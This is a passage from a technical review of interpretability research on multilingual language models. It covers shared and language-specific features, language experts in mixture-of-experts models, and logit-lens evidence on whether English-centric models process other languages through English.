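Harrasse and colleagues report that the share of other languages' features that are also English features rises from 77% to 84% as English's share of the training data grows. These figures don't fit their definition, under which a feature belongs to a language if at least half the sequences it is active on are in that language. A feature could then belong to two languages only if exactly half of those sequences were in each, so the overlap should be close to zero. The published figures must come from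 some other calculation, and they are poor evidence that training on more English makes other languages share more of its features.

### Swapping the output language

In the last layers, a few features are active on 50–100% of the tokens in one language. The tokens where they are inactive are mostly at the start of a sequence, when the text could still be English, French or German. The attribution graphs link these features directly to the tokens and to features in early layers. English has fewer of them than the other languages, and it also has the fewest neurons on LAPE's lists.

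Harrasse and colleagues tested these features on prompts such as "Autumn, Winter, Fall, and Spring are the four". They set the late features of the prompt's language to zero, then added another language's features at the activations they have on a translation of the prompt. The right word in the new language rose sharply in the model's ranking. They usually had to change other features too, or try several strengths, to bring it to first place. They give no overall success rate. The late features clearly influence the output language, but they don't seem to control it by themselves.

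### Why minority languages do worse

Even the model trained on equal amounts of each language does better in English. Harrasse and colleagues attribute this to the tokeniser and to weak features in the middle and late layers.

There is fairly strong evidence that the tokeniser puts Arabic at a disadvantage. It splits Arabic into 1.97 tokens per word and English into 1.53, although it was built from equal amounts of both. Its splits also rarely match the meaningful parts of Arabic words. For example, it splits *al-radar* ("the radar") into *al-r*, *ad* and *ar*, but *reading* into *read* and *ing*. The first few layers have to reassemble the Arabic words, and the fragments have weaker links to the features needed for the answer. The "balanced" training mix is also less balanced than it looks, because the same number of tokens contains about 22% fewer words in Arabic than in English.

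Harrasse and colleagues looked for weak features by training a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German and comparing its features before and after. The largest changes were in the last layers, where features came to favour the target language more strongly. But further training on Arabic optimises a model to predict Arabic tokens, so the last layers would probably change most whatever the original problem was.

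Harrasse and colleagues also examined wrong answers to the question about the opposite of "men". In these cases, features that copy "men" from the prompt outweighed those that produce "women". Strengthening the "women" features and weakening the copying features corrected the answers. However, they tried strengths of up to 30 in each direction to find ones that worked, and a large enough push towards "women" might correct the answer even if the original error had another cause.

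With real languages, the tokeniser's effect is hard to separate from the effect of the languages themselves. In *An In-Vitro Study on Cross-Lingual Generalization in Language Models*, Cosma (2026) avoids this problem by generating two languages with the same grammar but different word forms. This lets Cosma independently vary the minority language's share of the training data, the tokeniser's training and the vocabulary size.

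### When one model merges two languages

Two languages can have similar representations without sharing them. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models that had each learned a single language. A rotation fitted on translated sentences was enough to carry facts, such as a country's capital, from one model's hidden states to another's. This worked between English and each of French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. Zhang and colleagues saw the same kind of convergence in the circuits of GPT-2 and the Chinese model CPM. But a single model trained on two languages could also keep a separate, similar set of representations for each, and a fact learned in one language would then not be available in the other.

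In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a model merge the copies. They trained six-layer transformers with about 2 million parameters on facts about when and where invented people were born and died. Each of the two "languages" was a set of sentence templates made of random tokens, but the names, cities and years were the same in both. If the languages were English and Spanish, the training text would include "Alice Brown was born in Berlin" and "Alice Brown nació en Berlin".

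Some facts appeared in both languages and the others in only one. After training, Blum and colleagues tested each single-language fact in the other language. All the models recalled facts with over 99% accuracy in the language they had learned them in, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. One model transferred years perfectly but not cities.

To measure how far a model had merged its languages, they compared hidden states just before the answer:

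unification = average of (similarity across languages / similarity within a language)

The score compares different wordings of the same fact, dividing their cosine similarity across languages by their similarity within a language. If these are 0.45 and 0.9, the score is 0.5. The score had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy across languages. In a model trained with 8% of facts in both languages, the hidden states grouped by language rather than meaning at an early checkpoint, and the model never transferred facts reliably. A model trained with 30% showed this grouping less strongly and eventually reached 100% accuracy.

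That correlation alone doesn't show that merging causes transfer, because repeating more facts in both languages could increase both merging and transfer. Blum and colleagues therefore also changed how much a language in the training text reveals about the facts and how easily the model can identify that language.

**How informative the language is.** Suppose Spanish text mentions Madrid more often than London, and English text does the reverse. Before the model has learned where each person was born, it can lower its loss by guessing the city from the language. The last column shows, in nats, how much knowing the language reduces uncertainty about the city.

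| | Madrid: Spanish / English | London: Spanish / English | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts | 80 / 20 | 20 / 80 | 0.19 |
| Balanced by adding 120 facts | 80 / 80 | 80 / 80 | 0 |
| Imbalanced by adding 120 facts | 140 / 20 | 20 / 140 | 0.32 |

Blum and colleagues changed their artificial data in the same way, adding the same new facts in either the language that lacked them or the one that already had more. The imbalanced models consistently transferred facts worst. Balancing helped even when no fact appeared in both languages, so the benefit can't come from translations. In the imbalanced models, the difference between languages accounted for a larger share of the variation in the hidden states early in training. This share shrank later but stayed larger than in the balanced models.

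Tokenisation affects how easily a model can identify the language. If each word is one token, *nació* identifies Spanish at once. If each letter is a token, the model has to combine several letters to tell Spanish from English, because both languages use *n*, *a* and *c*. Models with letter tokens transferred facts between languages better, but this may have another cause, since letter tokens also change the length of every sentence and how the model stores words.

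A second comparison avoids this problem. Both sets of models used letter tokens, but in one set the second language was in capitals, so *NACIÓ* was recognisable from its first letter. With the same share of facts in both languages, the models trained on lower-case text transferred more. This is good evidence that making a language easy to identify can keep it separate. Using more sentence templates also improved transfer, while training ten times as long or on ten times as many facts did not.

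### Do real languages follow the same rule?

Blum and colleagues suggest that this is why languages with their own script, such as Greek, benefit less from what a model learns in others. For four released models, including Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, they measured how many tokens each language shares with English. The more tokens two languages shared, the more consistently the models answered factual questions in both, with an average correlation of 0.69.

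Languages that share tokens are often related, and many have plenty of training text, so the correlation between vocabulary overlap and transfer could have several causes. With Japanese or Chinese as the starting language instead of English, overlap explains less than 1% of the variation in transfer.

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tests this more directly with English and Persian, which have different scripts and share little vocabulary. The researchers chose facts that appear in the English training text and removed every mention of their subjects from the Persian text. The model could then recall in Persian only a small fraction of what it had learned in English, and most of that was general facts rather than facts related to Persian culture.

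The result fits Blum and colleagues' account, but a difference in how names were written could explain it more simply. Their artificial languages spelled names identically, whereas in the Persian experiment the model had to recognise a name like *Darwin* in a script that its training text never used for that name. It might have failed to recognise the name even if the two languages shared everything else.

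### Models with built-in modules

A mixture-of-experts model has ready-made parts that could each handle one language. In place of a single feed-forward part, each layer has many separate ones, called experts. A small network called the router gives each expert a score based on the token's hidden state h, and only the K highest-scoring experts process the token:

output = α_1 f_1(h) + … + α_K f_K(h)

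Each f is the output of a chosen expert, and the weights α come from the router's scores and add up to 1. The model can have many parameters while using only a small fraction of them on each token. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and uses eight per layer for each token. Training usually includes a penalty for sending too many tokens to the same experts.

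An early search for language experts, in *ST-MoE* (Zoph, Bello and colleagues, 2022), found none in the encoder of a multilingual model. It did find experts for numbers, proper names, and conjunctions and articles, each of which handled several languages. The researchers thought the balancing penalty was a likely reason. The penalty applied to small groups of sequences, often in only one or a few languages, so every expert had to take some tokens from every language. Averaging the penalty over more varied text would make it easier for experts to specialise by language.

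Later studies found language specialisation, mostly outside the middle layers. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, ran translated sentences through four decoder-only models: Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE, GPT-OSS-20B and OLMoE. For each layer, they compared the router's average expert weights for a sentence with those for its English translation. The weights differed most in the early and late layers and least in the middle. Phi-3.5-MoE was an exception in its first layer, where the same few experts handled every language. OLMoE, which was trained almost entirely on English, showed the pattern clearly only for languages it could partly handle, such as French and Chinese.

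Middle-layer routing for a language was usually closer to the routing for English when the model had high reading accuracy in that language. In OLMoE, the correlation between reading accuracy and routing difference from English was between −0.80 and −0.95 in every middle layer. The correlation was weaker in GPT-OSS, at −0.40 to −0.60. For Bambara, which all four models handle very poorly, routing stayed different from English throughout.

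To test whether the routing affects performance, Bandarkar and colleagues found middle-layer experts that were especially active on English maths questions and made the router favour them in other languages. Average accuracy on maths questions in ten languages rose from 76.4% to 78.0% in Qwen3, from 57.5% to 58.9% in Phi and from 68.9% to 71.5% in GPT-OSS. The gains are small, and the researchers had to tune the method separately for each model, but the results suggest that the models have useful maths experts that they don't always use when the question isn't in English.

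Bandarkar and colleagues also report that no expert specialised in both a task and non-English text, and take this as evidence that the models separate language from reasoning. Their high threshold for specialisation makes this result less striking. Only 22 of the 3,584 experts in Qwen3's 28 middle layers qualified as maths experts, so assigning specialisations at random would also produce little overlap.

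### Removing a language's experts

In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3-30B-A3B needs its language experts. They called an expert "exclusive" to a language if it was among those the router chose most often for that language, and if that language accounted for more than a threshold share of the expert's use across all the languages tested. They then stopped the router from choosing one language's exclusive experts in the early, middle or late layers.

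The table gives the percentage of maths questions the model answered correctly in each language, and the percentage of its answers that were in the right language.

| | Correct: intact | Early experts off | Middle experts off | Late experts off | Right language: intact | Late experts off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 84.8 | 53.6 | 84.0 | 72.4 | 97.6 | 24.8 |
| Swahili | 54.8 | 6.8 | 48.0 | 20.4 | 90.8 | 85.6 |
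| German | 88.8 | 85.6 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 12.4 |
| Japanese | 85.6 | 82.8 | 86.0 | 82.8 | 74.8 | 50.8 |
| Spanish | 92.8 | 92.4 | 92.8 | 91.2 | 95.6 | 90.4 |
| French | 86.4 | 87.2 | 86.4 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 3.6 |
| Chinese | 90.0 | 84.4 | 90.0 | 87.6 | 95.2 | 89.2 |
| English | 92.8 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 98.8 |

Without its late French experts, the model almost never answered in French but solved as many problems as before. The early experts mattered more for understanding the question, at least in Bengali and Swahili. Removing one language's experts lowered average accuracy in the other languages by at most 2.7 points and barely affected how often the model answered in those languages. The late experts for Bengali, German and French are therefore necessary for writing in those languages and separable. This is some of the clearest evidence of separable parts in any model, though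 it concerns which language the model writes in rather than its ability to solve problems.

Chen, Cai and colleagues also conclude that the middle layers are language-neutral, because removing the exclusive experts there did little harm. But few experts in those layers meet their definition of exclusive, so the test removed less of the model there. Removing equal numbers of experts at each depth would be a fairer comparison.

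They found the most exclusive experts for English and Chinese, few for languages such as French and German, and more for Bengali and Swahili. They suggest that languages with little training text depend on their own experts because they have poor access to the shared ones. The choice of languages may explain part of this pattern. An expert that served both Bengali and Hindi would count as exclusive to Bengali here, since Hindi was not in the main comparison. An expert that served both French and Spanish would be less likely to count as exclusive to either.

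### Changing the mix after training

Those experiments used released models with fixed training mixes. In *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026) changed the mix by further training two finished 30-billion-parameter models on about 60% Hebrew and 40% English text. The models were Qwen3-30B-A3B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano, which combines a few attention layers with Mamba layers, which process sequences differently.

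They compared how strongly the router favoured each expert in the two languages:

preference = (Hebrew − English) / (Hebrew + English)

"Hebrew" and "English" are the average weights that the router gives the expert on text in each language. Experts with a value above 0.1 counted as Hebrew-specific, those below −0.1 as English-specific, and the rest as shared. The table includes a similar comparison for Japanese, using a version of Qwen3 that other developers had trained further on a large Japanese corpus.

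| | Experts for the other language | English experts | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, before Hebrew training | 28 | 44 | 56 |
| Qwen3, after | 22 | 19 | 87 |
| Nemotron, before Hebrew training | 18 | 16 | 94 |
| Nemotron, after | 0 | 1 | 127 |
| Qwen3, before Japanese training | 25 | 36 | 67 |
| Qwen3, after | 23 | 20 | 85 |

In Qwen3, most of the change comes from experts that had favoured English and came to serve both languages. The number of experts specific to Hebrew or Japanese hardly fell. Before the training, the last layers of both models sent Hebrew tokens to a narrow set of experts. Afterwards, Hebrew tokens were spread across a wider range of experts than English tokens in most layers.

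The counts understate how specialised the experts are. Each model has thousands of experts, but the rows add up to 128 because Bar Joseph and colleagues averaged expert 1's language preference across all layers, then did the same for expert 2, and so on. The numbering is arbitrary, so expert 17 in one layer has no special connection to expert 17 in the next. If one strongly favoured Hebrew and the other English, their average would be close to zero and they would count as shared. So the finding that 127 of Nemotron's 128 experts are shared doesn't mean that nearly every individual expert serves both languages.

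Comparing expert use within each layer is more reliable. The average cosine similarity between Nemotron's expert use on Hebrew and on English rose from 0.82 to 0.96, so its routing for the two languages did become more similar.

It's less clear that the new mix caused the change in routing. The further training included a balancing penalty, and when Bar Joseph and colleagues turned it off in a trial run, the routing stayed closer to the original, so the penalty must account for some of the change. A run with the same penalty and mostly English text would show how much of the change the penalty caused.

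### What holds beyond small models

Languages share the most in the middle layers, both in studies that set the training mix from the start and in studies of routing. Harrasse and colleagues' 12-layer models and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is about 170 times larger, both rely mainly on shared parts in those layers and on more specialised ones near the output. The first result comes from learned features and the second from routing decisions, so an artefact of either method is unlikely to explain both.

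The effect of the training mix on this pattern is much less certain. The evidence that the pattern survives when English makes up 90% of the text, or none of it, comes only from models with about 178 million parameters. The evidence that informative and easily identified languages remain separate comes from even smaller models. Blum and colleagues found similar results in models a tenth and ten times that size, but the largest had only about 20 million parameters. The Hebrew and Japanese experiments used full-size models, but these had already trained on trillions of tokens in other language proportions.

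Harrasse and colleagues found that the training mix barely changed the pattern of specialisation across layers, while Bar Joseph and colleagues found more sharing between languages after training on a more balanced mix. Both can be true, since a model can become less specialised overall and still be most specialised near the output. The experiments on artificial languages also suggest that equal amounts of text may not be enough for sharing. A model trained on equal amounts of Hebrew and English could still represent them separately if the Hebrew text were mostly about Israel and the English text mostly about the United States. None of the larger experiments varied the subject matter while keeping the amount of each language fixed.

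## Whether English-centric models work through English

Languages share the most features in a model's middle layers. Since many models learn mostly from English text, those shared features might be English. A model asked a question in French might translate it, work out the answer in English and translate the answer back. Sharing doesn't require English, since the GPT-2-style model that Harrasse and colleagues trained without any English also shares features between languages. But a model trained on 90% English text could still work through English.

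### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

After the last layer, a model normalises the hidden state h and multiplies it by a matrix U, which holds one output vector for each token in the vocabulary. Hidden states have the same length at every layer, so researchers can apply this step to a middle layer too:

P(next token | h) = softmax(U × norm(h))

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, uses softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. These are the probabilities the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing to the hidden state.

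In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to LLaMA-2. They needed prompts with an obvious next word that belongs to only one language, which ruled out words like *an*, common in English, French and German. They found 139 Chinese words that are a single token in LLaMA-2's vocabulary and have a single-token English translation. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then *fleur* ("flower") and an opening quotation mark, after which the model should write 花. The other two tasks were repeating a Chinese word and filling the gap in a Chinese definition.

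In the 70-billion-parameter version, translation into Chinese went through three phases:

1. In layers 1 to 40, the lens reads almost nothing. The predictions have an entropy of about 14 bits, close to the 15 bits of a random choice among 32,000 tokens.
2. In layers 41 to 70, a few tokens take most of the probability, and *flower* is more likely than 花.
3. In layers 71 to 80, 花 takes over.

The same sequence appeared in the smaller versions and in the gap-filling task. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of Chinese rose as early as that of English. For French, German and Russian, English still rose first. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the tokeniser caused this difference, because all their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian.

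Wendler and colleagues think the middle layers contain concepts rather than English words, although these readings look like translation into English. In their view, the output vectors of English words happen to lie closer to those concepts than the output vectors of other languages do. They measured how closely the hidden states line up with the vocabulary's output vectors, on a scale where a typical output vector scores 100%. The score stays around 20% until layer 70 and then rises to 30%. Most of a middle-layer hidden state therefore points in directions that hardly affect the lens.

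A toy example shows how this could work. Let the first number in each vector stand for the meaning "flower" and the second for the language, positive for English and negative for Chinese:

| | Output vector | Score for hidden state (2, 0) | Score for hidden state (2, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *flower* | (3, 1) | 6 | 3 |
| 花 | (2, −1) | 4 | 7 |

The hidden state (2, 0) has no language component, yet the lens rates *flower* e², or about 7, times as likely as 花 because the English word has the larger meaning component. When a later layer adds −3 to the second number, 花 becomes about 55 times as likely as *flower*. The lens output changes from English to Chinese even though the model has only added a language to a language-neutral concept.

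### Three accounts of the middle layers

The boldest account is that models translate into English. Zhao and colleagues proposed a version in 2024 in which a model converts its input to English, reasons in English while drawing on knowledge from several languages, and then generates the answer in the required language (described in Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025, *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*). Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) similarly argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that models choose the words that carry the meaning in a representation space closest to English, whatever the language of the prompt.

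Wendler and colleagues propose that models use a language-neutral space that leans towards English. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) extends this idea to pictures and sound, and proposes that the lens decodes the shared space into whichever language dominated training. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) uses activation patching to look for language-neutral concepts. In one experiment, the researchers copied the hidden state of the last token in a German-to-Italian prompt into a French-to-Chinese prompt about a different word. If the model then writes the German prompt's word in Chinese, the copied state must have supplied the concept without its language. The paper concludes that concepts are language-neutral. Chen and colleagues, who found neurons that are necessary for all six languages they tested, also reject the idea that models think in English.

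On the third account, languages remain largely separate. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, asked models the same multiple-choice questions in several languages. They attributed inconsistent answers to processing in the subspaces of individual languages, and found that larger models' hidden states were more likely to depart from the space shared across languages. But pushing the hidden states towards that space improved accuracy and made answers agree more often with the English ones, so the models must have a useful shared space, even if they don't always use it.

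The lens can't distinguish the first account from the second, because both predict English words in the middle layers, but a translation test might. French and German have informal and formal words for "you" (*tu* and *vous*, *du* and *Sie*), while English has only *you*. A model that reduced French sentences to English words before writing German would have to guess the pronoun whenever nothing else in the sentence showed how formal it was, whereas a neutral concept could keep the distinction.

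### Models with other training mixes

If the lean towards English comes from the mix of languages in the training data, a different mix should change it. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three 13-billion-parameter models. LLaMA-2's training data contained almost no Japanese. Swallow is LLaMA-2 with further training on about 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese. *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with a newer LLM-jp and added models built for Chinese, French and Arabic.

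Most Japanese words take several tokens, so the researchers measured the probability of each token given the correct earlier ones and multiplied these probabilities. Trinley and colleagues used the lens on three more models, with words in 13 languages. The table shows the lens results from the middle layers. The first three rows come from filling gaps in Japanese definitions, and the last three from translating English words into Chinese.

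| Model | Main training languages | Languages in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | English | English |
| Swallow 13B | English, then mostly Japanese | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp 13B | English and Japanese equally | Japanese, with very little English |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | English |
| Aya-23-8B | 23 languages | Mostly English, with several others |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 7B | English, then Chinese | Chinese |

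LLM-jp doesn't always lean towards Japanese. In the 2024 experiments, the lens showed more Japanese than English when the model was writing Chinese, and more English than Japanese when it was writing French. In the 2025 translation tests, the lens first showed the dominant language closer to the source language, then shifted in later layers to the one closer to the target. The results for French and Arabic are less reliable because some of the English test words are also French words and nobody checked the Arabic translations by hand.

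Zhong and colleagues also tested whether the middle layers favour American facts. Asked in Japanese when the school year starts in Japan, LLaMA-2 favoured September, when the American school year starts, in its middle layers and reached the correct answer, April, only near the final layer. Asked in Japanese for the official language of "our country", it answered 英語, the Japanese word for "English". Swallow and LLM-jp correctly answered "Japanese".

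These mistakes don't require translation into English. LLaMA-2 learned mostly from American and other English-language text, so an American fact could win even if the middle layers stored facts in no particular language. The answer 英語 shows that a model can have the American answer and the Japanese word at once. (The set of such questions was small, at 49.)

### How often English appears in ordinary sentences

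Single-word tasks may lead a model to settle on one concept early. Schut and colleagues instead had four models write 720 sentences each, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the lens before the model wrote it. When Llama 3.1 70B was writing in French about a boat on a lake, the lens showed *water*, *lake* and *sun*, but no English equivalents for small grammatical words such as *du* and *le*.

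For Mandarin sentences, the share of words with an English equivalent in the lens was 71% in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Only Aya officially listed Mandarin among its languages. Trinley and colleagues report overall figures of about 70% for Gemma and 50% for Aya, so Aya's lower score isn't limited to Mandarin.

The training mix doesn't explain the gap between Mixtral and Llama 3.1, which both officially support French and German. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models have less room for separate languages and so rely more on English, but Aya has half as many parameters as Llama 3.1 70B and relied on English less. The percentages would also be easier to interpret with a control, such as how often the German equivalent turns up while a model writes French, because a lens that reads many layers will find some related words by chance.

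In their second experiment, Schut and colleagues computed a direction for a topic, such as the difference between the hidden states for "love" and "hate", and added it to the hidden states while the model wrote. Directions computed from English sentences made the model use the intended word more often than directions computed from sentences in the language it was writing. They argue that if the space were language-neutral, directions from every language should work equally well.

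That holds only if all the directions are equally accurate. These models perform best in English, so English sentences may give the most accurate estimate of a language-neutral concept. Another of their results supports sharing across languages. They mixed the hidden states for the same question about a country's capital, asked in two languages, and accuracy generally stayed between the scores for each language alone. The output language changed with the mixture, although the models tended to answer in English.

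### Is Aya-23 different?

Trinley and colleagues conclude that Aya-23-8B uses several languages at once, whereas Llama 3.1 relies on English. The readings differed significantly between the two models for 8 of the 13 languages. They also depended more on the target language of the translation than on the source language.

Their main example has two weaknesses. First, the models were translating from English, so the English word was already in the prompt, and a middle layer that merely copied it would appear to be working through English. Wendler and colleagues avoided this by translating from French, German and Russian. Second, Aya's middle layers also contained Japanese, which Trinley and colleagues attribute to its relationship with Chinese, but the two languages share many written characters, and they acknowledge that their word lists probably still overlapped somewhat. *Cost of Reasoning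 in non-English Languages* (2026) doesn't use the lens to distinguish Japanese from Chinese, and counts only English and non-English tokens.

Trinley and colleagues also used Kojima and colleagues' method to find neurons in Aya that distinguish text mixing two languages from other text. They found that the neurons most active on mixed text were mostly in layers 27 to 31, near the output, and suggest that balanced training is the reason. However, language-selective neurons also cluster in the later layers of Llama 3.1, so balanced training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

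English still appears inside newer models that write out their reasoning before answering. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, lens readings switched to English at earlier layers in Qwen-3 than in two models adapted to Japanese. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that predictions develop through the layers in much the same way in every language, and broadly as they do in English. They take this as a sign of an English-centred pathway, but a language-neutral pathway that English also uses would produce the same result.

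### BLOOM and the tuned lens

BLOOM would be a natural comparison for LLaMA-2 because only 30% of BLOOM's training text is English, but the logit lens works badly on it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM 560M, the lens often returned the token the model had just read instead of a plausible next one. On a French prompt, the lens would then return French tokens whether or not the model was working through English. The lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, but there is little reason to ask whether that model takes a detour through English.

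The lens assumes that every layer writes its information in the same format as the last one. Belrose and colleagues therefore fit a correction for each layer ℓ:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ)

The matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ convert that layer's format into the final one. Training adjusts them so that the reading matches the model's actual output as closely as possible. On BLOOM 560M, the tuned lens predicts the next token much better than the plain one.

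The tuned lens fixes the poor predictions but can't show whether the model works through English. If a model represented "flower" in English before writing 花, the tuned lens would learn to turn the English state into 花, because that is the model's final output. Wendler and colleagues rejected the tuned lens for this reason.

The text used to fit a lens also affects its output. Belrose and colleagues fitted BLOOM's lens on the Pile, which is mostly English. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted separate lenses on English and Chinese text and applied them to the same hidden states of Ministral-3-8B. They used a newer type, the Jacobian lens, which also estimates from sample text how to map a middle-layer state to the output. At one layer, the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens for every prompt. Two lenses fitted on different samples of the same language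 gave different top tokens at most 10% of the time.

When the two lenses gave different words, the meaning was often the same. He and colleagues split the output vectors into shared features and found that the same feature contributed most to both lenses' top tokens for up to 78% of prompts. So one hidden state can give an English word through one lens and a Chinese word through another, largely because of the same feature.

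### Readable but unused

Even a perfect lens would show only what a hidden state contains, not whether the model uses it. *MicroLens* (2026) demonstrates this using questions that need an intermediate step, such as getting from Dallas to Texas. *Texas* is readable at the token for Dallas from layer 7, and replacing it there with another US state redirects the answer 92–98% of the time. It is just as readable later, at the last token of the prompt, but replacing it there almost never changes the answer. An English word that is readable while the model produces a French answer could likewise have no effect on that answer.

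In at least one case, an intervention supports the lens results. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) examines translation from English into several languages. With Norwegian Nynorsk as the target, the lens gives common English function words a combined probability of 0.01 at layer 16, 0.47 at layer 22 and 0.03 at layer 33. With Russian as the target, the probability of Cyrillic script stays at or below 0.10 until layer 23 and reaches 0.97 at layer 33. Activation patching also shows the model defaulting towards English and the Latin script before it switches to the target language. This fits the evidence from Gemma 3 that English is the default output and that a few attention heads override it. However, a default to English output does not establish that the model reasons in English, and the prompts here also started from English.

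### Translation through a shared space

*The Interlingua Hypothesis*, from September 2026, tests whether models translate by mapping a sentence into a space shared across languages and generating the translation from there. It covers 56 translation directions among eight languages. In both Llama 3.1 8B and Aya-23-8B, the attention heads shared by nearly all of these directions lie near the middle of the model.

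The new evidence comes from removing the ten most helpful heads for each target language, by replacing each head's output with its average. This lowered translation quality in all eight languages and both models, by about twice as much as removing random heads from the same layers. It also made the models worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on multiple-choice questions that involved no translation. The effect on grammar judgements was smaller, so the heads don't matter equally for every task.

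Two further experiments support the same conclusion. The sum of one number for the source language and one for the target explains 93% of the variation in translation scores between language pairs in Llama and 88% in Aya. If the models used separate machinery for each pair, the sum would probably explain less. In the second experiment, Llama was trained further on text that was 80% Xhosa and contained no paired translations. Its score for Xhosa-to-English translation rose from 16.8 to 24.8 BLEU, almost the same as the 24.9 it reached after training on paired sentences. As its comprehension of Xhosa improved, the model could evidently use its existing English ability.

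This evidence counts against largely separate processing, at least for translation, but it doesn't rule out English as the shared space. If Llama translated from French to Hindi through English, the quality would still depend on how well it handled each language separately, and it could use the same heads for every language pair. The similar results for Llama and Aya do suggest that an English-centric model and a multilingual one organise translation in much the same way.

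### How much of the difference comes from the method

In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied three methods to the same hidden states: the logit lens, the tuned lens, and Gaussian clouds like those Shani and Basirat used when they found no dominance of English in mGPT and BLOOM. On exam-style questions in languages other than English, the logit lens gave English much more weight than the other two methods, which favoured the question's language. The gap was widest in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama 3.1. Between half and three quarters of the way through Llama 3.1's layers, the logit lens still showed a lot of English, while the Gaussian clouds already favoured the question's language.

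The absolute amount of English found in these studies depends heavily on the method, and none of the three methods is neutral. The logit lens can find English in a hidden state that has no language, as in the toy example. The tuned lens is fitted to agree with the model's output, which is usually in the language of the question. A Gaussian cloud for French is fitted to the model's hidden states on French text, so it would label those states French even if the model had translated the text into English and kept only a small marker of the original language.

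Comparisons between models are more reliable when they use a single method. When Bayazit and colleagues applied the logit lens to translations between languages other than English, LLaMA-2 often gave a high probability to the English word. Aya-23 did so less, and Apertus-8B, a more multilingual Swiss model, did so even less. Zhong and colleagues and Schut and colleagues also found less English in models with more training in other languages, so the mix of training languages probably affects how strongly the middle layers favour English.

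Vocabulary could still account for part of the difference. LLaMA-2 has a small vocabulary that splits many Japanese characters into bytes, while the LLM-jp model in the 2024 comparison has a vocabulary about three times as large. When a middle layer of LLaMA-2 represents "music", that representation is close to an English token, but the vocabulary may have no single token for 音楽. Training two models on the same text with different vocabularies would show how much of the difference comes from vocabulary.

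The evidence therefore best supports a difference of degree between English-centric and multilingual models. Both have middle layers that languages share and later layers that determine the output language. In English-centric models, the shared concepts are closer to English words, and the target language tends to appear in later layers. The evidence that English-centric models translate whole sentences into English is weak, because every lens result that supports this is also consistent with a language-neutral space biased towards English. BLOOM can't yet be compared with other models in this way, because the plain lens often returns the model's input and the tuned lens is fitted to its output.

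## How specialisation changes with model size and training time

The lens works badly on BLOOM, but the model is otherwise well suited to studying how specialisation develops, because its developers released six sizes and checkpoints from training. Researchers can use the checkpoints to test whether a model starts with separate parts for each language and merges them later, and compare the sizes to test whether a larger model shares more between languages or uses its extra capacity to keep them separate.

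### The language signal during training

In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) followed BLOOM 560M and BLOOM 7.1B through training. Each has only a few public checkpoints, two of which seemed to be corrupted. They therefore also trained their own model, with about 257 million parameters, on equal amounts of text in 16 languages, and saved checkpoints much more often.

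The first test measured how well a linear classifier could identify a token's language from its hidden state. The classifier was trained on one random token from each of 100 sentences per language. After 1,000 training steps of BLOOM 560M, the classifier did well at every layer. After 400,000 steps, its accuracy was only 57% at the first layer. It rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14, and then climbed back to the earlier level near the output.

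Riemenschneider and Frank suggest that the middle layers become more language-neutral, but Basirat found that information about the language increases through all 24 layers of the fully trained BLOOM 1.7B. The classifiers may explain the difference. Riemenschneider and Frank trained theirs on 80 sentences per language, so it could easily miss a language signal that was small compared with everything else in the hidden state. The dip in its accuracy in the middle layers would then mean that the signal had shrunk but was still present.

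A simpler explanation for the drop at the first layer may be that attention heads copy from many preceding words early in training and become more selective later. This would make the language of tokens such as commas harder to identify, even if the languages were not merging.

### Neurons that predict a word sense

In their main experiment, Riemenschneider and Frank looked for neurons that predict a particular sense of a word, such as *earthquake*. For each of 200 senses, they collected 100 to 1,000 English Wikipedia sentences that contained it and 1,000 that did not, and machine-translated them all. They recorded each neuron's highest activation in each sentence and scored the neuron by average precision, which Kojima and colleagues had used to find language neurons. A neuron scores 1 for *earthquake* in Spanish if it is more active on every Spanish sentence with that sense than on any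 sentence without it.

They scored the neurons separately in each language, then compared the 500 best for the same sense:

overlap = number of neurons on both lists / 500

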